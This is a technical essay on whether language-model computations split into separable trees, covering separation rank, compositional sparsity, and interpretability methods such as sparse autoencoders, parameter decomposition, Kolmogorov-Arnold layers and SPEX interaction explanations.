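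A loss of 700 bits means that the best separable model typically assigns a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^210 times too low. But that is only 0.7 bits per token, and the per-token loss falls as passages get longer because the exponents are below 1. A single cut through the middle of a long text is therefore less damaging than the total suggests. However, a tree has to keep cutting the text into shorter blocks, which share more information per token, and the losses add up.

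The power law may not continue forever. Hilberg first proposed one in 1990, based on experiments in which people guessed the next letter of passages of up to 100 characters. Language models have greatly extended the range, but according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), such estimates converge so slowly that the growth may still be an effect of limited length.

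### Direct links or a shared topic

Trees would be more likely to work if the blocks depended on each other only through something they share, such as a topic. In the bilingual example, the blocks are independent once the language is known, so within each language the log-probability splits exactly into a sum over blocks. If the blocks of real texts were also independent given a short description of topic and style, one could draw a tree for the log-probability with that description held fixed.

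Scheibner and colleagues measured how well four language models predict text as the context grows. On web text, the number of bits needed per character kept falling until the context reached about 10,000 characters. If characters interacted directly only within some fixed range, the number would stop falling once the context covered that range. The decline is therefore evidence of direct interactions over nearly 10,000 characters, unless it comes from a shared hidden variable such as the topic, which a longer context would identify more precisely. For poetry, the number leveled off much earlier, so whether language separates may depend on the kind of text.

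A hidden variable consisting of a fixed list of k numbers doesn't fit the power law well. A passage four times as long typically determines each number about twice as precisely, which adds one bit per number. The shared information then grows by k bits each time the length quadruples, whereas under a power law with exponent 0.8 it triples. Scheibner and colleagues add that, once the topic is known, the remaining text would have to be very predictable, at less than half a bit per character.

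Richer hidden variables may do better. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow improvement to uncertainty about the grammar of the particular text, which a reader narrows down while reading. Many settings of that model fit the data equally well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the model. The measurements show that blocks of text share a lot of information, but not how much of it comes from direct links between the blocks.

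### A single prediction can still split

The independence result applies to the probability of a whole text, but the score for a single next word can be additive even when the preceding words depend on each other.

Suppose a text ends in either "rum" or "milk", with equal probability. The word "sailor" appears in 80 percent of the rum texts and 20 percent of the milk texts, and "storm" appears in two-thirds of the rum texts and one-third of the milk texts. Within each kind of text, the two words appear independently. Seeing "sailor" multiplies the odds of rum by 4, and seeing "storm" multiplies them by 2, so seeing both makes the odds 8 to 1. The logarithms of these factors add, so the difference between the logits for "rum" and "milk" separates exactly into a sum of one term for each word.

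Yet "sailor" and "storm" are not independent. They appear together in 30 percent of all texts, but if they were independent, they would do so in 25 percent. So mutual information between parts of a prompt doesn't prove that a logit can't be split.

A similar limit applies to generalized symmetry. If block A affected everything after it through one 16-bit number, at most 16 bits could pass from A to B, but real passages share roughly 700. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the size of a model's stored state limits how much information it can carry forward. Transformers can carry more because they store numbers for every earlier token. In experiments on 4,096-token passages, Mamba, a model with a fixed-size state, matched a similar-sized transformer early in the passages but fell behind later.

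This rules out a single summary number for all later predictions, but a tree built for each logit could use a different number. Showing that individual logits don't separate requires looking at how the model combines its inputs.

### Separation rank

When a function isn't a product, one can still ask how many products it takes to build it. The separation rank of a function, for a given split, is the smallest number of multiplicatively separable terms whose sum equals the function. If each group has only two settings, the function is a two-by-two table, and its separation rank is the ordinary rank of that matrix. Here are the probabilities for two blocks in English or French, with one row for each language of A and one column for each language of B:

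```
independent          always the same language

1/4   1/4            1/2    0
1/4   1/4             0    1/2
```

The left table has rank 1, because every entry is 1/2 × 1/2. The right table has rank 2, because it requires one product for "both English" and another for "both French". A table has rank at most 1 if its two diagonals have equal products, as on the left, which is the product version of the rectangle check.

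A plain sum g(A) + h(B) has rank at most 2, since it equals g(A) × 1 + 1 × h(B). The two simplest kinds of split therefore require a rank of 1 or 2, although a function that splits inside an outer function can still have a high rank.

The rank counts every term, however small. If the right-hand table had 0.26 on the diagonal and 0.24 off it, the rank would still be 2, but the mutual information between the blocks would be only about 0.001 bits. A high rank therefore rules out an exact product but doesn't show that a product would be a bad approximation.

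### What attention can combine

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, worked out how large the separation rank of a transformer can be. In an attention layer, each token's list of numbers produces three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives. In their simplified model, the output at position i is

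yᵢ = Σⱼ (queryᵢ · keyⱼ) × valueⱼ,

summed over all positions j, and over several such mechanisms ("heads") working in parallel. Each term multiplies three copies of the layer's input, so L layers compute a polynomial of degree 3^L.

To reach this result, Levine and colleagues removed three operations: the softmax, which turns the matches into fractions that add up to 1; the ReLU, a nonlinear function applied to single numbers; and layer normalization, which rescales each token's list. They argue that attention still does nearly all of the mixing between tokens without these operations. Their model also lets every token attend to every other token, while tokens in a language model attend only to themselves and earlier ones.

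The result depends on how the number of layers, L, compares with log₃ d, where d is the width (the length of each token's list of numbers). The bounds below hold for almost every choice of weights, where H is the number of heads and a = 2 − L − log₃ 2.

| Depth | Bounds on log₃ of the separation rank |
|---|---|
| L below log₃ d | From 3^(L−2) × (log₃(d − H) + a) to (3^L − 1)/2 × log₃(d + H) |
| L above log₃ d | From about dL/2 to about 2dL, with smaller corrections |

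In the first range, each added layer roughly cubes the rank. In the second, each added layer multiplies the rank by a very large factor that depends on the width. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so it is far past the 8.6-layer threshold. For a simplified network of that size, the lower bound on the rank is around 10^250,000.

Actual prompts can't use all that capacity. The theorem treats embeddings as freely adjustable numbers, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half of a 1,000-token prompt has only about 10^2,349 possible settings, and the separation rank can't exceed that number. Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, found a related limit in the table of embeddings. Apart from slowly growing factors, the logarithm of the separation rank grows no faster than the depth times the width or the table's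 rank, whichever is smaller. A model that reads single bytes has a vocabulary of only 256, so making it much wider than 256 adds little.

Levine and colleagues also proved that, in their model, the separation rank is the same for every split into two equal halves. Separating the first half of a text from the second gives the same rank as separating the odd-numbered words from the even-numbered ones. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, instead have a low rank for splits between distant regions and a high one for splits that separate neighbors, because they combine neighboring inputs first. A researcher looking for a tree in a convolutional network would therefore try splits between distant regions first, but the design of a transformer doesn't suggest which splits to try.

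All of this describes what the architecture can represent. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and a trained model could have an enormous rank and still be close to a low-rank function. One would have to measure trained models to find out. Levine and colleagues tested their theory on ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers, which include the operations the theory leaves out. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones beat shallower ones only above a certain width, and this width grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. That supports their account of depth, but it doesn't test whether trained models separate.

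### Words that change partners

A tree uses each input in only one branch, while a transformer uses each token as a query, a key and a value in every layer. This reuse rules out a tree only if the function can't be rewritten so that each input appears in one branch, because the tests depend on the function's outputs and not on how they are computed. For example, a program that computes xy + xz uses x twice, but the same function can be written as x(y + z), which splits into x and y + z.

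Pronouns provide an example. In "Anna apologized to Maria because she had been rude", the rude person is Anna. Replace "apologized to" with "forgave", and it is Maria. Now suppose a model reads the sentence, followed by "The rude one was", and has to supply the name. Let v be 1 for "apologized to" and 0 for "forgave". Let x be 1 if the first name is Anna and 0 if it is another name, and let y be the same for the second name. The score for "Anna" is then

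f = vx + (1 − v)y.

The verb v determines which of the two names, x or y, counts. For either verb alone, the function depends on a single name. But a tree has to cover both verbs, and v interacts with both x and y, so the additive test puts all three inputs in one group. If the inputs are treated as continuous, the symmetry test fails for every pair. For the two names, the gradient is (v, 1 − v), whose direction changes with the verb. For the verb and the first name, it is (x − y, v), whose direction depends on the second name, and the remaining pair fails in the same way. The correct tree is a single junction with three branches, which gives no more information than a list of the inputs.

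In longer texts, more words can influence each pronoun, so the group of words that can't be separated grows. It also grows when words change position. A separate tree for each sentence would avoid this growth but wouldn't describe the model as a whole.

One could also divide all possible inputs into regions and use a simpler function in each. In this example, each verb would have its own region. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such a division always exists. It is useful only if there are few regions, because a division with one region for every text is just a list of the model's answers.

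### A sparse graph is not a tree

Danhofer and colleagues are much more hopeful about structure in general. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from small functions that each take only a few inputs, and the number of small functions grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs to the whole function. They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A language model computes its logits in a limited number of steps, so the function it computes is compositionally sparse too.

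The proof starts from a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the machine changes one symbol based only on that symbol and the machine's current state. One can therefore write the computation as a network of logic gates, with a layer for each step. Each gate needs only a few inputs, and a moderate running time requires only a moderate number of gates. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, Poggio (2025) adds that a small neural network can replace each gate.

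The same researchers argue that this is why deep networks cope with many inputs. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs with error ε, a deep network with matching structure needs on the order of d/ε² parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need (1/ε)^d. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the deep network needs 800 parameters and the shallow one may need 100 million.

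Poggio's example is a product of eight variables, multiplied in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, which forms a tree. In general, though, the computation forms a directed graph in which several later steps can use the same intermediate result. The pronoun function, for example, can be written as the circuit "(v and x) or (not v and y)", which takes only four gates with at most two inputs each. This circuit is very sparse, but the function has no informative tree because v feeds two of the gates.

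Copying each shared part turns any such graph into a tree. But if each of 30 successive steps uses the previous result twice, the tree has over a billion leaves. The same input also appears at many of them, so the tree no longer sorts the inputs into separate groups.

Trees cover far fewer functions than sparse graphs do. Eight on-or-off inputs allow roughly 10^77 possible functions. A graph of at most 255 three-input selectors, each using one of its inputs to choose between the other two, can compute any of them. Binary trees that use each input once and pass a single on-or-off value up from each junction can compute at most 4 × 10^13. So compositional sparsity gives almost no reason to expect that a function can be written as a tree.

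Knowing that a sparse graph exists doesn't help anyone find it either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies), no efficient method can learn every moderately sized circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. So in the worst case, black-box tests can't recover the graph. Many special classes of circuits are learnable, though, and Danhofer and colleagues expect worked intermediate steps to make learning much easier.

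Researchers who have a model's weights already have one sparse graph, since the network consists of additions, multiplications and other small operations. That graph has not made language models easy to understand. A function also has many sparse graphs, and which one a network learns is among the open problems that Danhofer and colleagues list. They suggest that attention finds sparse structure by concentrating on a few tokens, which differ from text to text. If they are right, the model's structure is simple for each text but changes between texts, as in the pronoun example.

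### Too complex for any short description

Some researchers doubt that people will find any readable structure in a network's individual parts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares AI models to the weather and the brain, which have "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Meteorologists don't predict storms by following single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that studying single neurons will work better.

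They also argue from the size of the models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may have to fit in about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured the model's behavior, they reason, a far smaller model would probably have worked just as well. A shorter description therefore has to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are. In their AI Frontiers article, they also mention a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

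Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a general reply to this kind of position. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He accepts that current methods may be inadequate and takes that as a reason to look for better ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Neither reply shows that the explanations will be short, and a system can have many interactions even if every part of it can be inspected.

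The argument from size is weaker against trees than against full explanations, because a tree doesn't have to reproduce the model. Suppose someone runs two unrelated terabyte-sized models on separate inputs and adds their outputs. The combined system is twice as large as either model, but one junction describes exactly how the two combine, even if nobody understands either one. A tree on 1,000 inputs has at most 999 junctions and fits in a few kilobytes, however complicated the functions at those junctions are.

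The weak connections are the more serious problem, because small interactions across a split can add up to a large error. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study pressure systems. A model could have simple structure at that level even if its tokens and neurons don't split into separate groups.

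## Whether a language model's computation splits in any internal variables

If a language model computes with internal variables that separate, people have failed to find trees only because they looked in the wrong variables. Since 2024, several groups have searched for better internal variables, mostly for reasons unrelated to trees. They wanted variables with few connections between them, which make a network easier to read, but having few connections is not the same as being separable.

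Suppose a layer computes an output y from four features. A feature is connected to y if the first derivative of y with respect to it isn't zero, and two features interact if the mixed second derivative of y with respect to both isn't zero. The sum y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has four connections and no interactions, so it splits completely. The product y = x₁x₂ has only two connections, but it doesn't split additively because x₁ and x₂ interact.

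The computation from one layer to the next also splits into smaller, separate computations if the features of the two layers fall into groups with no connections between the groups. Having few connections doesn't guarantee such a split. Two layers of 1,000 features each have a million possible connections, and if only 3,000 exist, placed at random, about 94 percent of the features still belong to one connected group.

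### Rotated activations

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) looked directly for groups of features. It assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that a linear change of variables could find them all. The method first rotates a layer's activations to line up with the directions in which they vary most, and drops the directions in which they hardly vary. It then computes the derivatives of the next layer's features on many inputs, rotates again to line up with the directions that affect the next layer most, and drops those with no effect. Finally, a clustering algorithm looks for groups of features with more connections inside them than chance would produce.

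This worked fairly well on toy networks. In an image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the best of five networks trained on a simple arithmetic task, the groups mostly matched separate parts of the algorithm, although this required adjusting the clustering. The groups in the other four networks were less clear.

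Tests on two language models, GPT-2 small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (one million), found no evidence of groups. Removing 80 to 95 percent of the connections across GPT-2 small's main layers raised its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, by 0.1. Even 5 percent can leave many connections. If two layers have 768 features each, it is about 29,000, or 38 per feature. Two features that track a token's position were connected to most of the outputs of an attention layer, which would be enough to join nearly all the features into one group.

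The researchers suspected that superposition made their assumption wrong for language models. The negative result is therefore evidence against one family of variables, but it does not rule out larger families.

### Larger dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which can contain many more features than the layer has dimensions. The dictionary is learned by training the network to reproduce the activations accurately. A transcoder is similar, but it approximates the layer's computation instead. It replaces the layer with a much wider one in which only a few units are active at a time.

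The variables a transcoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and a geometric comparison indicated that the larger dictionaries split old features into narrower ones instead of finding new ones. So two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features, and the trees drawn with them may not match.

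This matters especially for a search for splits, because narrow features seem to interact less. In the extreme case, a dictionary has one feature for every training text. No two features are active together, so the data contain no interactions and the function looks perfectly additive. But this split only lists texts and their answers, so it is another version of the change of variables that explains nothing.

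Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make the connections between features sparse as well as the features themselves. They trained one autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs, and penalized the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. The models had 70 to 410 million parameters, and their MLP layers process each token's activations separately. With 32 active features on each side, a token has at most 1,024 connections. Far more of these were negligible than with ordinary autoencoders, and at moderate strength the penalty worsened the model's predictions only slightly.

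Farnik and colleagues also compared trained models with models that had random weights, a control that a search for variables needs. The connections were much sparser in the trained models, so the sparsity reflects something the models learned. Readable features are weaker evidence of learning, since earlier work they cite found that ordinary autoencoders score about equally well for readability on trained and random models.

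They also varied one input feature at a time and found that most output features changed linearly. Lowering an input feature by 1, when its median value was 2.5, changed the output by nearly the amount that the derivative predicted in 97.7 percent of cases. This is consistent with additive structure, but also with a product such as xy, which is linear in x for any fixed y. A test for a split has to change two features together, as the rectangle check would. The 32 features active on one token make only 496 pairs to check, but other tokens activate other features, so the groups could still differ between tokens.

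Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, trace transcoder features through all the layers of a production model. Each graph covers one prompt and shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI credit the method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviors. They also note that the graphs don't fully explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and that the connections are so noisy when combined across prompts that every prompt needs its own graph. Later work by Anthropic explained more of the attention patterns, but the resulting circuits are usually still complicated.

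Even a complete attribution graph would not show whether the computation splits. Its arrows show how strongly one quantity influenced another but not the function that relates them, a limitation Bushnaq and colleagues also note in their own graphs. For example, the graphs for x + y and xy both have one arrow from x and one from y.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for the variables in a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method that expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction in the output. Training favors decompositions in which any given token needs only a few pieces, and the model must still work when the others are removed or weakened in any combination.

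The last condition guards against lists of special cases. If a piece exists only to reproduce one text, leaving it switched on during another text adds something irrelevant and spoils the output. In practice, the method kept using 6,500 to 7,000 pieces (counting those needed at least once per million tokens) when the number available varied by a factor of eight.

They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding table. The average token needed 205 pieces. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation needed to train an equally good model.

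| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| All pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together reproduce the model well, but the few that a token supposedly needs reproduce it only roughly. When Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to choose harmful strengths for the unneeded pieces, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The small effects that the decomposition ignores can therefore add up to a very large one when the strengths are chosen to do harm. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an optimizer can exploit random interference between parts that are truly unused.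 But an exact split would leave no interference between groups to exploit.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing for separate groups. Two pieces can interact when they feed the same neuron, because the neuron's response to their combined input generally differs from the sum of its responses to each. The researchers measured how much each pair of pieces overlapped in the neurons they feed and in the tokens on which both matter. In the first layer, many of the strong interactions fell into blocks matching clusters of pieces the researchers had already identified. Most of the rest involved a few pieces that interacted with almost all the others. The second layer had an especially large number of interactions, and the researchers suspect its decomposition went wrong.

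We might expect blocks because training should discourage interactions between unrelated computations. If one part of a layer recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another does arithmetic with months, any interaction between them could corrupt both answers. But the few pieces that interact with everything would prevent an informative tree even if the blocks were otherwise perfect. In the pronoun function, vx + (1 − v)y, the verb v has this effect because it interacts with both names, x and y. Once v is fixed, the function is a sum of an x part and a y part. A model with this structure could still be usefully described by holding the widely shared variables fixed and splitting the rest. The evidence for the blocks is weak, though. The measure shows where pieces could interact but not how those interactions would affect the model's output, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it crude.

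Another of their experiments happens to include all four measurements needed for a rectangle check. Given text with an open angle bracket, the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. Removing one piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The effects don't add as probabilities, because removing both would then give 0.158 + 0.243 − 0.547, which is negative. The first removal divides the odds of a closing bracket by 6.4, and the second divides them by 3.8. If the effects were independent on this scale, removing both would divide the odds by 24, and the measured factor is 25.

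So the two pieces act almost additively on the log odds, although the attribution graph shows that the piece in the earlier layer acts partly through the later layer. This result covers one pair on one prompt, chosen because both pieces mattered there, and doesn't establish the same for thousands of other pairs. But it shows that a nearly exact split can exist between internal variables of a language model, and that measuring it takes only four runs.

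### Networks trained for simple structure

Researchers can force a model to have simple structure during training instead of searching for it in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while setting most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss.

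Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, using learned mappings to translate between their activations, but that work is preliminary.

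A circuit can be small without being separate from the rest of the network. The four main components that close a string have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In a circuit that counts brackets, six components have 283 connections, and some components omitted from the simplified description add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight that can be understood on its own can still belong to many circuits, so interpretable weights don't imply separate groups.

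Nevertheless, the bracket circuit contains a real split. Its task is to decide whether to close one list or two nested ones. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. For a text of n tokens, the circuit therefore computes roughly

f = F((g(t₁) + g(t₂) + ... + g(tₙ)) / n),

where g is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token. For a fixed length, this is generalized separability, and its tree has one junction with a branch for every token.

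The formula also predicts that the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.1 among 20, the same as one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail to close both brackets when a nested list was long, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A language model can thus contain a tree-like computation that explains its behavior, at least on a narrow task where researchers have isolated the part responsible.

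Sparse training favors few connections, both within and between groups. Training for modularity would penalize only the connections between groups. If the penalty removed all of them, the network would split exactly into independent networks whose outputs add. But such a network couldn't learn the pronoun function if the verb and the two names were in different groups. How much enforcing splits would hurt performance therefore depends on how often language requires that kind of choice.

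### Language models with additive layers

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are partly separable by design. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) replaces the MLP layers of small transformers with Kolmogorov-Arnold layers. In its main model for studying learned curves, which has about 10 million parameters, each output of a Kolmogorov-Arnold layer is a sum of 384 one-variable functions, one for each input. The layer is therefore additively separable in its inputs, and researchers can plot each of the model's 884,736 functions.

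At small scale, this family of designs did not clearly reduce performance. On a test of English grammar, models of about 14 million parameters averaged between 62.4 and 63.1 percent, whether they had ordinary MLP layers or one of two Kolmogorov-Arnold variants. But at the size of GPT-2 small, a version with additive layers had a higher error than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, and a different variant with 286 million parameters also did worse than a standard model.

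Each individual function is a flexible curve made of segments on a grid. These curves were easy to summarize only when they had little freedom. The next table shows how many of the most active curves could be fitted almost perfectly by a simple formula, such as a cubic.

| Grid size | Curves that a simple formula fits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93–97% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 13% |

The models had similar losses at all three grid sizes, so the formulas at grid size 2 are simple mostly because such a small grid limits the shapes the curves can take, not because training produced a simpler solution.

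Additive layers don't make the whole model additive either. Two of them in a row can multiply their inputs, as the KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on xy did. Between the layers of a transformer, attention also mixes information from different tokens. Guaranteeing a split at every layer is possible, and practical at small scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the computation from the model's first inputs to its final output splits at all.

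### Formulas in place of layers

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, replaced whole MLP layers of a language model with formulas. They first compressed the activations to a smaller set of variables, the directions of greatest variation, then used a program to search for a formula for each output in terms of these variables. Replacing between one and seven layers made the model 2 to 19 percent faster and reduced its memory use by up to 18.7 percent, but the model predicted text less well.

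Most of the increase in the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, came from compressing the variables. In most of the configurations tested, compression alone raised perplexity nearly as much as compression with formulas. So formulas can describe what a layer does to a few combined variables, but those variables don't contain all the information the layer uses. This is evidence against a simple description in a small set of linear variables, but it leaves open whether a larger set would separate. A tree converter could easily run on a compressed layer because it has few inputs, but the tree would describe only the part of the computation that the compression preserved.

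### One sum, several computations

Finding good internal variables would not settle what kind of tree to draw, because a function and the computation behind it can split in different ways. Addition is an example. As a function, a + b is the simplest case of additive separability.

The arithmetic task on which Bushnaq and colleagues tested their rotated variables was addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers x and y between 0 and 112, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Transformers tend to learn a method that resembles reading a clock. They turn each number into an angle, add the angles by combining sines and cosines, and give each possible answer a a logit of roughly

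Σ_k c_k cos(2πk(x + y − a) / 113).

Each k is a frequency, meaning how many times the clock hand goes around as a number rises from 0 to 113, and c_k is the weight the network gives that frequency. The sum includes only a few frequencies. In the network with the clearest groups, the most important were 49, 38 and 36.

Each logit depends on x and y only through x + y, so the tests find generalized separability, and the tree is one junction that joins x and y. That tree is correct, but it contains no information about frequencies. A lookup table that stored the same logits for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers would have the same tree.

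For each frequency, the network has internal variables for the sine and cosine of both angles. The logit is a sum over frequencies, so the tree over these variables has one branch per frequency. Within a branch, the variables for x multiply those for y, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. Every branch therefore contains both x and y, while the tree over the inputs puts them on separate branches. Both trees are exact for the idealized formula.

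The parallel groups are redundant. With exact arithmetic, any one frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest logit, but at weight 1 the lead over the nearest wrong answer is only 0.0015. With all three frequencies at equal weight, the lead grows to 0.52. Removing frequency 49, a third of the mechanism, reduces the lead to 0.04 but leaves every answer right, so checking only the answers would not reveal the removal.

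The tree over the inputs covers every input the network can receive, because x and y can be chosen independently. The internal variables are all computed from those same two numbers, so changing the angle for frequency 49 while leaving the angle for frequency 38 alone puts the network in a state that no input produces. A split between the frequencies therefore describes how the network responds to such changes, but doesn't show that any part of the input acts independently of another.

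Researchers who studied addition in language models in 2025 also found overlapping mechanisms working in parallel. Suppose one mechanism estimates that 47 + 38 is between 80 and 90, while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 85, but each uses both numbers, and neither produces the full sum by itself. The model may also not compute exactly a + b. When Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a language model's arithmetic, they found systematic errors, so a test on the model's own outputs would find at best an approximate split.

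Networks designed to be readable can also compute a function differently from how its formula is written. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a Kolmogorov–Arnold network that can multiply on the function sin(x)/x. It fitted the function accurately, but none of the curves inside it was close to a short formula. A version that could choose standard functions during training did find the expected factors, sin(x) and 1/x. The outputs alone can't show which factors a network uses, because for any function m that is never zero, sin(x) × m(x) and 1/(x × m(x)) have the same product as the expected factors. A researcher therefore has to look inside the network, which the separability tests were designed to make unnecessary.

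## Whether sparse interactions between parts of a prompt can replace the tree

A function can have an uninformative tree and still contain few interactions. The pronoun function, vx + (1 − v)y, has only two interactions, one between the verb and the first name and one between the verb and the second, so a short list of interactions describes it better than its tree does. Since 2025, researchers have had a practical way to look for such lists in language models, one prompt at a time.

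Sparse-interaction methods divide the prompt into parts, such as words or sentences, and mask some of them by replacing each with a placeholder. The model's score for a given answer then depends only on which parts remain. A prompt with n parts has 2^n masked versions, and researchers hope that a few interactions between parts are enough to predict the score for any version.

### Eight versions of a sentence

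*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose we mask only "never", "fails" and "impress". Here are made-up scores for how positive a model rates each version.

| Words that remain | Score |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −1 |
| impress | 3 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | −3 |
| fails, impress | −3 |
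| All three | 4 |

The rectangle check on "never" and "fails" gives a mismatch of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 when "impress" is masked, and 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 when it is present. So the two words interact, and they interact more strongly when "impress" is present.

The Fourier transform, best known for splitting sounds into frequencies, has a version for on-or-off inputs that separates these effects. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for "never", "fails" and "impress", each with the value +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is masked. Any function of the three is a sum of their products, each with a coefficient. To find a coefficient, multiply every score by the value of the product and take the average. For w₁w₂, the product is +1 when both words or neither are present (scores 0, 3, 1 and 4) and −1 otherwise (scores −1, −1, −3 and −3), so the coefficient is (8 + 8)/8 = 2. The full result is

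f = 0.25w₁ + 0.25w₂ + 0.25w₃ + 2w₁w₂ + 1.25w₁w₂w₃.

Masking each word with probability 1/2 makes the products uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, as in functional ANOVA. The pair "never fails" accounts for 70 percent of the variance, the three-way interaction for 27 percent, and the separate words for 3 percent. The best additive approximation therefore misses 97 percent of the variance, and it wrongly assigns positive sentiment to "never" and "fails". Kang and his co-authors describe additive methods making the same mistake on this sentence.

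SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides the total change in score among the words using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), only products of an odd number of inputs affect these values. In the example, each word gets 4/3, and the largest interaction, w₁w₂, does not affect this value.

The Möbius transform starts from the fully masked sentence and measures what each added word or combination contributes. The seven contributions are then −1, −1, 3, 3, −5, −5 and 10, none of them close to zero, so the same function is sparse in the Fourier description but not in this one. The Möbius transform also amplifies noise. Computing an interaction among ten words requires adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, which multiplies independent random errors by 32, whereas computing a Fourier coefficient averages the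 errors out. An earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice for this reason, and Kang and colleagues switched to the Fourier version.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A prompt with 1,000 parts has about 8 trillion possible interactions of up to five parts. Older methods fit a coefficient for every interaction of up to d parts, so their computation grows as n^d for a prompt with n parts. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids this by assuming that only a few coefficients are large, and that these involve few parts, usually fewer than five.

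SPEX begins by restricting the masks so that coefficients merge. If we always mask or keep "never" and "fails" together in the example, there are four versions of the sentence instead of eight. Since w₁ = w₂, the product w₁w₂w₃ equals w₃, and the two terms merge into one with coefficient 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. For a real prompt, SPEX combines eight random patterns into 256 masks, which sorts all 2^n coefficients into 256 bins. Each bin gives only the sum of its coefficients, but if few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

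To identify that coefficient, SPEX runs the masks again with some words flipped, so that they are present where they were masked before and vice versa. Flipping "never" reverses the sign of every term that contains w₁, which changes the bin from 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5 to 0.25 − 1.25 = −1. The negative sign shows that the dominant term contains "never". Flipping "fails" or "impress" also makes the bin negative, so the dominant term is w₁w₂w₃.

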